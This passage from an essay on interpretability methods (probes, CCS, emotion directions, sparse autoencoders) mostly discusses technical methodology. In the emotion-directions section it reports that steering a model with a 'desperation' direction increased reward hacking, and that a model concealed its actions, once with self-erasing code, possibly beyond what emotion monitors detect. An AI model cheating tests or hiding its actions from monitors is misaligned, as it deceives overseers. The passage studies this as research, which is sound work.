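The other difference is that a language model has to learn human categories as part of its training. Brains evolved long before anyone wrote about greed or attention, so there is no strong reason to expect these words to match separate mechanisms in the brain. A language model, however, learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote. Writers call characters greedy, describe what greedy people do and have other characters complain about it, so a model that keeps track of greed will predict such passages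 better than one that does not. Human categories may well fit the model better than they fit the brain.

In the podcast debate, Buzsáki said that other animals form categories from their own experience, whereas people also learn them from others through language, so someone can have a concept of giraffes, angels or the NASDAQ index without having encountered any of them. He considers this a drawback because people start to treat a thing as real once an authority has named it. A model trained only on text learns all its categories through language. Even if "greed" is a poor guide to the brain, it may be a good guide to such a model, because the model learned from people who use the word.

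By this argument, outside-in methods should work better on language models than Buzsáki thought they did on brains, but the argument has weak points. Human writing contains more than one ontology. If languages and cultures divide greed differently, as Buzsáki suggests, a model trained on many of them may learn several overlapping categories where an English-speaking researcher expects one. Training also reinforces any regularity that helps the model predict text, including patterns in formatting, spelling or particular websites that no writer ever named. So even if the model learns most human categories, they may be only a small part of what it distinguishes.

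Learning from human examples also doesn't ensure that a network will use a human method. People chose modular addition as the task for one small network and were still surprised that it used a Fourier transform to solve it. Networks that learn from something other than language, such as the positions in a board game, are even less likely to share our categories.

Finding a category with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, a model may need to represent which character is greedy to continue a novel. If the same model gives a user self-serving advice, the direction for greed in fictional characters may play no part in producing that advice.

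## What do probes and contrastive directions take from the researcher?

Before running a language model to find greed in it, a researcher decides that greed is a category worth looking for, collects texts that count as examples of it, chooses other texts to contrast them with, and picks the layer whose activations they will read. These decisions all help determine the resulting direction, and the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether they were sensible.

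### Categories the network does not have

A probe can separate even the arbitrary category "French or formal" in the toy network, whose two numbers record language and tone. Contrastive directions are no safer. Suppose a researcher treats "French and formal" as a single concept, perhaps because they study diplomatic letters. The one sentence in this category has the activation (2, 1). The other three sentences average (0.67, 0.33), so the contrastive direction is the difference, (1.33, 0.67). Projecting the activations onto it, without rescaling it to length 1, gives these scores:

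| Sentence | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| French, formal | (2, 1) | 3.33 |
| French, informal | (2, 0) | 2.67 |
| English, formal | (0, 1) | 0.67 |
| English, informal | (0, 0) | 0 |

A threshold of 3 picks out formal French without error, although two independent factors produced the data. A researcher who reports only accuracy will miss a warning sign in the scores. If "French and formal" were one all-or-nothing concept, the other three sentences should score about the same as each other, but informal French scores almost as high as formal French.

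A linear probe would have worked for almost any category. Four sentences can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and the probe can separate the groups in all of them except the one that puts formal French with informal English. Longer activations make the problem worse. With 4,000 entries per activation, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,001 examples, unless the examples happen to line up in some special way. Researchers therefore test probes on examples left out of training. This catches labels with no pattern behind them, but not "French and formal", because new formal French sentences would also score above 3.

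A badly matched contrast causes a related problem. A second researcher wants the direction for "French" but has only official documents in French and casual messages in English, and so gets the mixed direction (2, 1) described earlier. Its cosine is 0.89 with the language direction and 0.45 with the formality direction, where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. It is also parallel to the first researcher's (1.33, 0.67). The second researcher calls this direction "French" and the first calls it "French and formal", and it perfectly separates each researcher's examples. Better matching would have helped the second researcher, but people can match examples only on properties they have thought of.

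### Control tasks

A probe may also learn a category itself instead of reading it from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise individual words from their activations can do well by memorising the usual one for each word.

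Hewitt and Liang designed a control task that a probe can learn only by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb every time. Grammatical information in the activations does not help predict these tags. They then defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

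| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe with a hidden layer can combine the entries of an activation in more complicated ways than a linear probe can. It was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on parts of speech, but it also learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often mistagged "Systems" as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected separately that the word had a plural ending and that it was part of a name, then combined the two itself, like the probe in Olah's dog-head example.

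Control tasks can also change which layer a researcher would choose as representing a category. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to individual words being easier to recognise in the first layer, so the probe there can rely more on memory.

Later work disputed the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes. The ideal solution is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective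 of those compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise, so it questions the assumption that activations can't contain anything that helps with random labels.

Current studies adapt the idea to particular rival explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks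 a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, on average by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position.

But ruling out position or memorising as explanations for a probe's success doesn't show that the researcher has named the right category. A probe for "French and formal" could be highly selective in a network that represents language and tone only separately. Barez and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

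### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to remove one of the researcher's contributions, the labels. They wanted to find out what knowledge a language model contains, even when its output is false or people can't supply the right answer. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".

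The two versions differ in their last word and in which of them is true. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", and training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

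Neither term in this formula uses the right answers. The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy when asked directly, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. CCS therefore looked like a way to recover correct answers from a model when its output is wrong. However, the formula doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one, and for simplicity Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way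 to decide this, in principle, without labels.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the formula has no special connection with truth. For any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, a probe can output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. A loss of zero is therefore no evidence that the probe has found knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows only that such probes can exist, not that training finds them.

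Their experiments tested what training does find. They gave film reviews to a language model called Chinchilla, using contrast pairs that stated the review was positive or negative. CCS classified the reviews well on these prompts. They then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data did much the same. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. A model tuned to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

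Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent. The same problem occurs in the toy network, where language changes an activation by 2 and tone by only 1. A search for the largest difference among the four sentences returns language, even if the researcher wanted tone. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an unstated assumption in CCS. Burns and colleagues subtracted the averages to remove the largest difference between the two versions of each question, which is their wording, and assumed that the next largest would be knowledge.

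Farquhar and colleagues also cite a finding that taking the main direction of difference between the paired activations works about 97–98% as well as CCS. So the pairs, for which the researcher has already chosen truth as the category, matter much more than the consistency formula.

### From readable to used

A network may not use a direction even if the researcher has named it correctly. Suppose the next layer of the toy network uses the first number to set the language of the output and doesn't use the second. A probe for formality would still be 100% accurate, but setting the second number to zero for every sentence would not change the output. Testing the probe on more sentences would never reveal that the network doesn't use formality, whereas this single intervention does.

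Interventions are also limited, because they can show that a direction affects the output without showing that its name is right. Suppose a researcher calls the mismatched direction "diplomatic register". Adding (2, 1) to informal English, (0, 0), produces the activation for formal French, and the output switches to French. The experiment seems to confirm that the network uses diplomatic register, although only the language part of the direction had any effect. Adding (2, 0) and (0, 1) separately would show this, but only someone who already suspected that the direction had two parts would try it.

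The output of language models alone also shows a gap between having a category and using it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories such as emotion and social life, then compared how often each category came up for each word in the models' answers and in those of human volunteers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models relied too much on word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely. But when asked to rate words on a named dimension, such as emotion or morality, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. A researcher who used only the rating task would overestimate how much the human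 categories shape what the models write unprompted.

### 171 emotions in Claude

"Emotion" is one of the words Buzsáki distrusted. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues turned 171 emotion terms into directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers picked the terms, and Claude itself wrote stories depicting each emotion, under a prompt that forbade the emotion word and its synonyms. The researchers then derived one direction per term from Claude's activations. They offered several kinds of evidence that the directions are named correctly, and other researchers have since examined most of that evidence.

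The first kind is geometric. Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and by arousal, from calm to excited, and the 171 directions form roughly the same pattern. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar arrangement in three openly available models, and presents this agreement between independent studies as stronger evidence for coherent representations of emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeats the work on a version of Gemma that hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. The arrangement therefore doesn't depend on one company's model. But all these models learned from human writing, and the researchers applied human emotion terms to each one, so the agreement doesn't show that emotion is the best description of what the models represent.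 The replication also cites a study in which the strength of the arousal axis depended on the texts the researchers used.

The next kind of evidence is that researchers can recognise the emotion of a new story from the activations, even though the story never names it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats this test without a language model's activations. It represents each story by the average of its word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word. With twelve emotions to choose from, these averages identified the right one 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Forbidding the emotion word evidently didn't remove the other vocabulary that goes with an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues haven't released their stories, so the paper tested new ones written under the same rule. Its result is still a serious problem for the decoding evidence,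 because a method that ignores context and word order passes the same test.

Steering results are harder to dismiss, since word vectors can't explain a change in Claude's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperation" direction increased reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass a test instead of doing the task. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts this result but doubts that the direction should be called "desperation". She suggests that Claude instead represents the situation it is in, such as having few options left or being monitored. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from stories about desperation will overlap with the one for having few options left. Adding it would then increase reward hacking for the same reason that adding (2, 1) makes the toy network's output French.

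Some of Peiris's evidence is persuasive. It comes largely from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In Anthropic's tests, the directions for the emotion "paranoia" and the personality trait "perfectionist" both made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. A shared component such as caution would explain this more simply than emotion does. Other evidence is weaker. While the model worked on an impossible proof, "desperation" rose, then fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and "satisfied" replaced it as the model presented a wrong answer. Peiris thinks satisfaction with a wrong proof is hard to explain as an emotion, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Steering also increased reward hacking without desperation showing in the text, and she argues that real desperation should have shown. This assumes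 that an emotion-like state always affects the tone of the output.

Peiris proposes a test that could decide between the two readings. In two episodes Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, once with code that erased itself. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features but published no emotion readings for them. If the features for concealment are strongly active while all the emotion directions stay flat, then something important lies outside the 171 directions. This is quite possible, since they span at most 171 of the thousands of dimensions in an activation. Anyone who monitored the model through its emotions would then miss the concealment. Such a result would not establish Peiris's own terms, however, because "having few options left" is also a description that a person chose.

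### Why stated assumptions help

These criticisms are possible because outside-in researchers have to state what they are looking for. Burns and colleagues published the consistency condition that truth was supposed to satisfy, so Farquhar and colleagues could show that other properties satisfy it too. Sofroniew and colleagues described how they obtained their stories, so others could follow the same procedure and test how well word vectors would perform. A stated category can turn out to be wrong, and the experiments that show this often require few resources.

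People also have to ask some questions in their own terms. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that safety depends on knowing what an AI system believes and what its goals are. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active isn't enough, because both are active in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". A system that believes a war has started is also very different from one whose goal is a war. Chalmers grants that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms that researchers may have to refine or replace as they learn more. On this view, human categories are a starting point, which is close to what Buzsáki came to accept about memory and planning.

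The defence works only to the extent that researchers state and test their assumptions. Sofroniew and colleagues released neither their code nor their stories, so the Gemma replication had to reconstruct both and fill in missing steps. The replication also assumes that emotions are linear directions, and it includes no steering. Researchers can also reject a category without having a better one. Peiris could propose a test for "desperation" because she already had another description of the same episodes.

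## What does dictionary learning take from the researcher before any feature is named?

Before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher chooses the text, the layer, the number of dictionary entries and the sparsity level, and assumes that concepts are separate directions that add together. Each of these choices changes which features the SAE finds, even though the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance to look for a particular concept, such as greed, truth or desperation.

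The training text affects which features an SAE learns. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one activation. They varied the training text, for example by using only datasets built from Wikipedia or only datasets without Wikipedia material. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. Only 26% to 59% of the features matched, depending on the pair of dictionaries. The text may not account for all of the difference, because SAEs also differ between runs on identical text.

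The researcher's choice of layer affects which features dictionary learning finds. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured whether each feature was active on a single token or on many. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, so a researcher will find more features for individual words in an early layer than in a late one.

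The number of entries affects how finely the dictionary divides concepts. In a dictionary of 4,096 entries, Peng and colleagues found a feature active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film robots. In a dictionary of 131,072 entries for the same model, the robots and the electrical devices each had their own feature. Someone who trained only the smaller dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the robots from the devices.

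### An entry that the data did not require

In the toy network of French and English sentences, an SAE with room for three entries does better if it uses the third for formal French, alongside the entries for language and tone. Scaled to length 1, this third entry is (0.89, 0.45), and a coefficient of 2.24 on it alone gives the activation (2, 1).

| Sentence | Activation | Sum of coefficients, two entries | Sum of coefficients, three entries |
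|---|---|---|---|
| French, formal | (2, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2.24 |
| French, informal | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| English, formal | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| English, informal | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 6 | 5.24 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. The penalty is lower with the third entry. No other dictionary could lower it further, because every entry has length 1 and an activation's coefficients therefore can't sum to less than its length. The lengths here are 2.24, 2, 1 and 0.

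The third entry also changes what the other two features respond to. The encoder can produce the language coefficients in the table by subtracting twice the second number from the first. This gives 2 for informal French, 0 for formal French and −2 for formal English, which ReLU turns into 0. The language feature, which used to be active on both French sentences, is now active only on the informal one, and the tone feature is now active only on formal English. Someone who looked at which sentences activate each feature would conclude that the network distinguishes formal French, informal French and formal English but has no category for French. Researchers studying real dictionaries call this kind of loss feature splitting or absorption.

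Here the category "French and formal" comes from a penalty that adds up coefficients, not from a researcher's choice. It is easy to describe only because both concepts in the toy network have names. In a real network, an entry that lowers the penalty could combine any two things that often occur together, such as a topic and a habit of punctuation. Dictionary learning can therefore produce a category that is neither the network's own nor a human one.

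A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ needs the third entry, because without it the reconstruction of formal French would lose its tone. With $k = 2$, both sets of coefficients reconstruct everything and no penalty favours either, so the outcome depends on the random initialization.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A better formula can't remove this dependence completely. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved a theorem about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as the shape and colour of pictured objects. Fel, Lubana and colleagues summarise the theorem in *Archetypal SAE* (2025): an autoencoder's features aren't guaranteed to match those factors unless its design contains assumptions that fit how the data arose. They add that the theorem holds for any kind of data, including activations.

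A standard example shows why. Suppose that two concepts have independent strengths and that each strength follows the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, the strengths form a round cloud of points. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities that are also independent and also follow bell curves. The cloud looks the same either way, so no amount of data could show which pair of axes is the right one. In symbols, if the strengths $c$ follow standard bell curves and the activations are $h = Gc$, the covariance matrix $GG^\top$ describes the distribution of activations completely. Replacing $G$ with $GR$, where $R$ is a rotation, leaves it unchanged:

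$$(GR)(GR)^\top = G R R^\top G^\top = G G^\top$$

Sparsity can break this tie. If each concept is absent most of the time, most points lie along the axes and form a cross, and a rotated cross looks different from the original. An SAE therefore needs sparsity, or some other assumption, to have any chance of a unique answer. But sparsity suits a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which few sentences mention, better than one like formality, which almost every sentence has to some degree.

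Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general account of when the answer is unique. They treat concepts as hidden variables that produce the activations, and ask when two different sets of concepts would produce the same activations. In their smallest example, two activations, $u$ and $v$, each occur half the time. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces $u$ and one that always produces $v$. Another is that a concept $a$ occurs three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, while a concept $b$ occurs in the remaining quarter and always produces $v$. The probability of $u$ is still 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. But $v$ always comes from the same concept under the first explanation, and is equally likely to come from $a$ or $b$ under the second.

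Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem shows that whether extraction has a unique answer depends on the overlap between two sets of transformations of the concepts. One set contains the transformations that fit the researcher's assumptions about how the concepts are distributed, and the other contains those that fit the assumptions about how concepts turn into activations. The answer is unique if the sets share only harmless changes such as renumbering. In the bell-curve example, both sets contain the rotations, so the answer isn't unique. The theorem also covers noisy cases if the same noise process applies under every explanation, which the example with $u$ and $v$ violates. Researchers can use the theorem to check whether their assumptions are strong enough, but they need other evidence that the assumptions are true of a particular network.

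### Each design suits a different geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out the assumptions behind three common SAE designs by examining the set of activations on which a single feature is active. A ReLU feature is active wherever a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network stores temperature along one direction, with cold at 1, warm at 2 and hot at 3. A ReLU feature with a threshold of 2.5 is active on hot alone, and one with a threshold of 1.5 is active on warm and hot. No single ReLU feature is active on warm alone, because warm lies between cold and hot.

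JumpReLU, a variant that gives each feature a learned threshold for switching on, has the same limit. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input, which allows boundaries of other shapes. According to Hindupur and colleagues, TopK works when concepts differ in their angle from the origin and all need the same number of features.

They tested these claims on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. They scored features with F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every point of a concept and on nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, five concepts varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a concept only when $k$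 was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, in which features depend on distance instead of direction. Each feature has a stored point, and its coefficient grows as the activation gets closer to that point. The coefficients always sum to 1, and features whose points are too far away get zero. SpaDE scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, it had a perfectly matching feature for each part of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level differed for each part of speech. In the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE also matched ten classes of photographs best, with perfect scores for a few, including gas pumps and French horns.

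These experiments are good evidence that an SAE can miss a concept because of the concept's shape, but weaker evidence that SpaDE finds a network's own categories, since on the real networks success meant matching parts of speech or classes of photographs. A researcher who chooses an SAE design by such scores relies on human categories before naming any feature, although the geometric assumptions, such as the flat boundary, aren't human categories. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. SpaDE may divide a concept too finely, and they tested only concepts that exclude one another.

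### Concepts that form curves

Language models store several concepts, including temperature, along a curve rather than a straight line. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours. The days of the week form a loop, and the colours form a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Such curved sets are called manifolds. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the centre of those for one value to the centre of those for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the curves affect what the model does.

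An SAE can rebuild a curve in more than one way. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a dictionary with seven entries, one pointing at each day, rebuilds every day with a single coefficient. Three entries 120 degrees apart also work, with at most two coefficients per day, because every point on the circle lies on or between neighbouring entries. The larger dictionary has features that people would call "Monday" and "Tuesday", while each feature in the smaller one covers several days. Neither has a feature for the circle as a whole. Turning all three entries of the smaller dictionary by 10 degrees gives a different dictionary that works equally well.

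Bhalla and colleagues call the seven-entry solution tiling and the three-entry solution capture. They find that in practice SAEs mix the two, with many overlapping features active at each point, and they call this mixture dilution. To test SAEs on known curves, they built artificial data from such curves in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 entries on it. A small group of entries captured each curve best when about four entries were active at once. With fewer active, the SAE used the same entries for unrelated curves, and with more, it used many redundant ones.

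With a different dictionary size, the same loop that produced a "Tuesday" feature could produce features that cover half a week each, so a "Tuesday" feature doesn't confirm that the model divides the week as people do. Temperature has no natural number of parts, so the boundaries between its features come largely from the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features instead, using statistics on which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. On the artificial data, this recovered the original curves without labels. They consider it the best current option for real models but unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

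### The same data with a different starting point

When several dictionaries fit equally well, chance can determine which one a researcher gets. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed.

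Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features passed. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. After they trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

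Several of the researcher's choices affect these numbers. Larger dictionaries and higher values of $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found an overlap above 90%. The toy network suggests that ReLU SAEs may overlap more because the penalty favours one set of coefficients over the other, whereas a TopK limit of 2 allows both.

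The features that appeared in only one dictionary were often interpretable. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two were barely aligned (0.10). Each run therefore missed some features that a person would have found meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

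Their result could have different explanations. A network might have far more concepts than a dictionary has entries, so that each run finds a different sample of real ones. Or the runs might divide the same region of activation space in different, equally arbitrary ways. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a large study across seeds, models and SAE designs, found evidence for the second explanation. Features that recur across seeds contribute most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones contribute little and respond mostly to rare surface forms in the text. Although these features don't recur individually, they lie within the same lower-dimensional regions in every run, just as the three entries on the circle can turn without leaving their plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the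 distinct features from many seeds to build SAEs that were more stable and explained as much of the variance.

Runs with different seeds find different features, and these differences are arbitrary, but they don't come from anyone's idea of a country or a court case. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the runs share the same text, layer and form of decomposition. In the toy network, for example, every run that reached the lowest penalty would include the entry for formal French.

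### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers can also check whether features belong to a network by training an SAE on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the learned values with random ones that had the same mean and variance. In a second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. In a third, they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, even if the token had appeared before.

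They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on 100 million tokens for each version. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and they measured how well each description predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, while those for the control were close to chance. Among the smallest models, the descriptions worked noticeably worse for random networks, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

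The likely source of these readable features is the text. Most words are rare, so text is already sparse before a network processes it. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the coefficients $z$ stay the same, so each direction is active on the same inputs as before. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random ones may make their inputs even sparser.

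In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers, whereas features in trained networks became less specific to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average description scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more.

This result has more to do with human categories than the differences between seeds do. A feature for a single word in an untrained network comes from the vocabulary of the people who wrote the text, not from the researcher or from anything the network learned. So finding a familiar category in an unlabelled dictionary doesn't by itself show that the network learned it.

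In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made parts of the SAE random instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations of 100 numbers each, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The data satisfied the assumptions of dictionary learning, and the SAEs had 3,200 entries, one for each direction. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A batch TopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from directions that aren't the true ones, even when true ones exist.

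With real activations, from Gemma 2 2B, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values, and another let each direction move only slightly from its random start, to a cosine of no less than 0.8. The remaining version fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so that training could adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary. These are the scores that they report for the comparison:

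| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting given concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with slight movement is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept that was perpendicular to that point. Even so, the small differences between the columns seriously weaken such scores as evidence that an SAE has found a network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores may be necessary but aren't sufficient. The tests on descriptions and given concepts also measure how well features match categories that people understand, so they favour human-like features regardless of where those features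 came from.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Some researchers have responded by changing the design of SAEs. Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the best-matched entries of dictionaries from four runs. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE scored 0.54. Convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older form of dictionary learning, scored 0.93 but explained only 55% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for the SAE.

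Their archetypal SAE combines the advantages of both. In an ordinary SAE, an entry can point anywhere, including directions that no real activation comes close to. In an archetypal SAE, each entry has to be a weighted average of real activations. Fel and colleagues first reduced the data to 32,000 representative points, the rows of a matrix $C$, and then defined the dictionary as

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

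Each row of $D$ is an entry. The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets the entries differ from the averages. This version had a stability of 0.93 and still explained 89% of the variance. Part of the gain in stability may come from how the dictionary is initialized. In the published code, each entry starts at one of the representative points, so runs that share those points start from the same dictionary.

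Stability also doesn't ensure that the entries are right. In the toy network, (2, 1) is a real activation, so the archetypal rule permits the entry for formal French. Every run could include that entry, and the dictionary would then be stable but still combine two concepts into one. The rule also makes the dictionary depend more directly on the researcher's choice of data, because its entries are built almost entirely from that data.

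Fel and colleagues therefore also tested accuracy. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and gave each SAE as many entries as there were kinds of object. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE's best feature for each kind correctly indicated whether that kind was present in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for TopK. They also compared dictionaries with the directions that image classifiers use to assign classes. For the classifier ConvNeXt, the average alignment was 0.56 for the best archetypal version and 0.17 for TopK, where 1 would be perfect. This is a fair test of whether an SAE can find categories that a network really has, because training forced the network to use these classes, even though they are human categories. It can't show how well the SAE finds categories that nobody trained the network to use. Fel and colleagues also found some features without looking for them,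 including one for the shadows of dogs and one for barbers but not their customers.

### Are there atomic features?

Peng and colleagues respond in a different way, by asking what SAEs would find if networks did have a fixed set of concepts. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly

$$f(x) = Az(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ concepts, which Peng and colleagues call atomic features. For any input, at most $K$ of the coefficients in $z(x)$ are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough for the activation to determine the coefficients.

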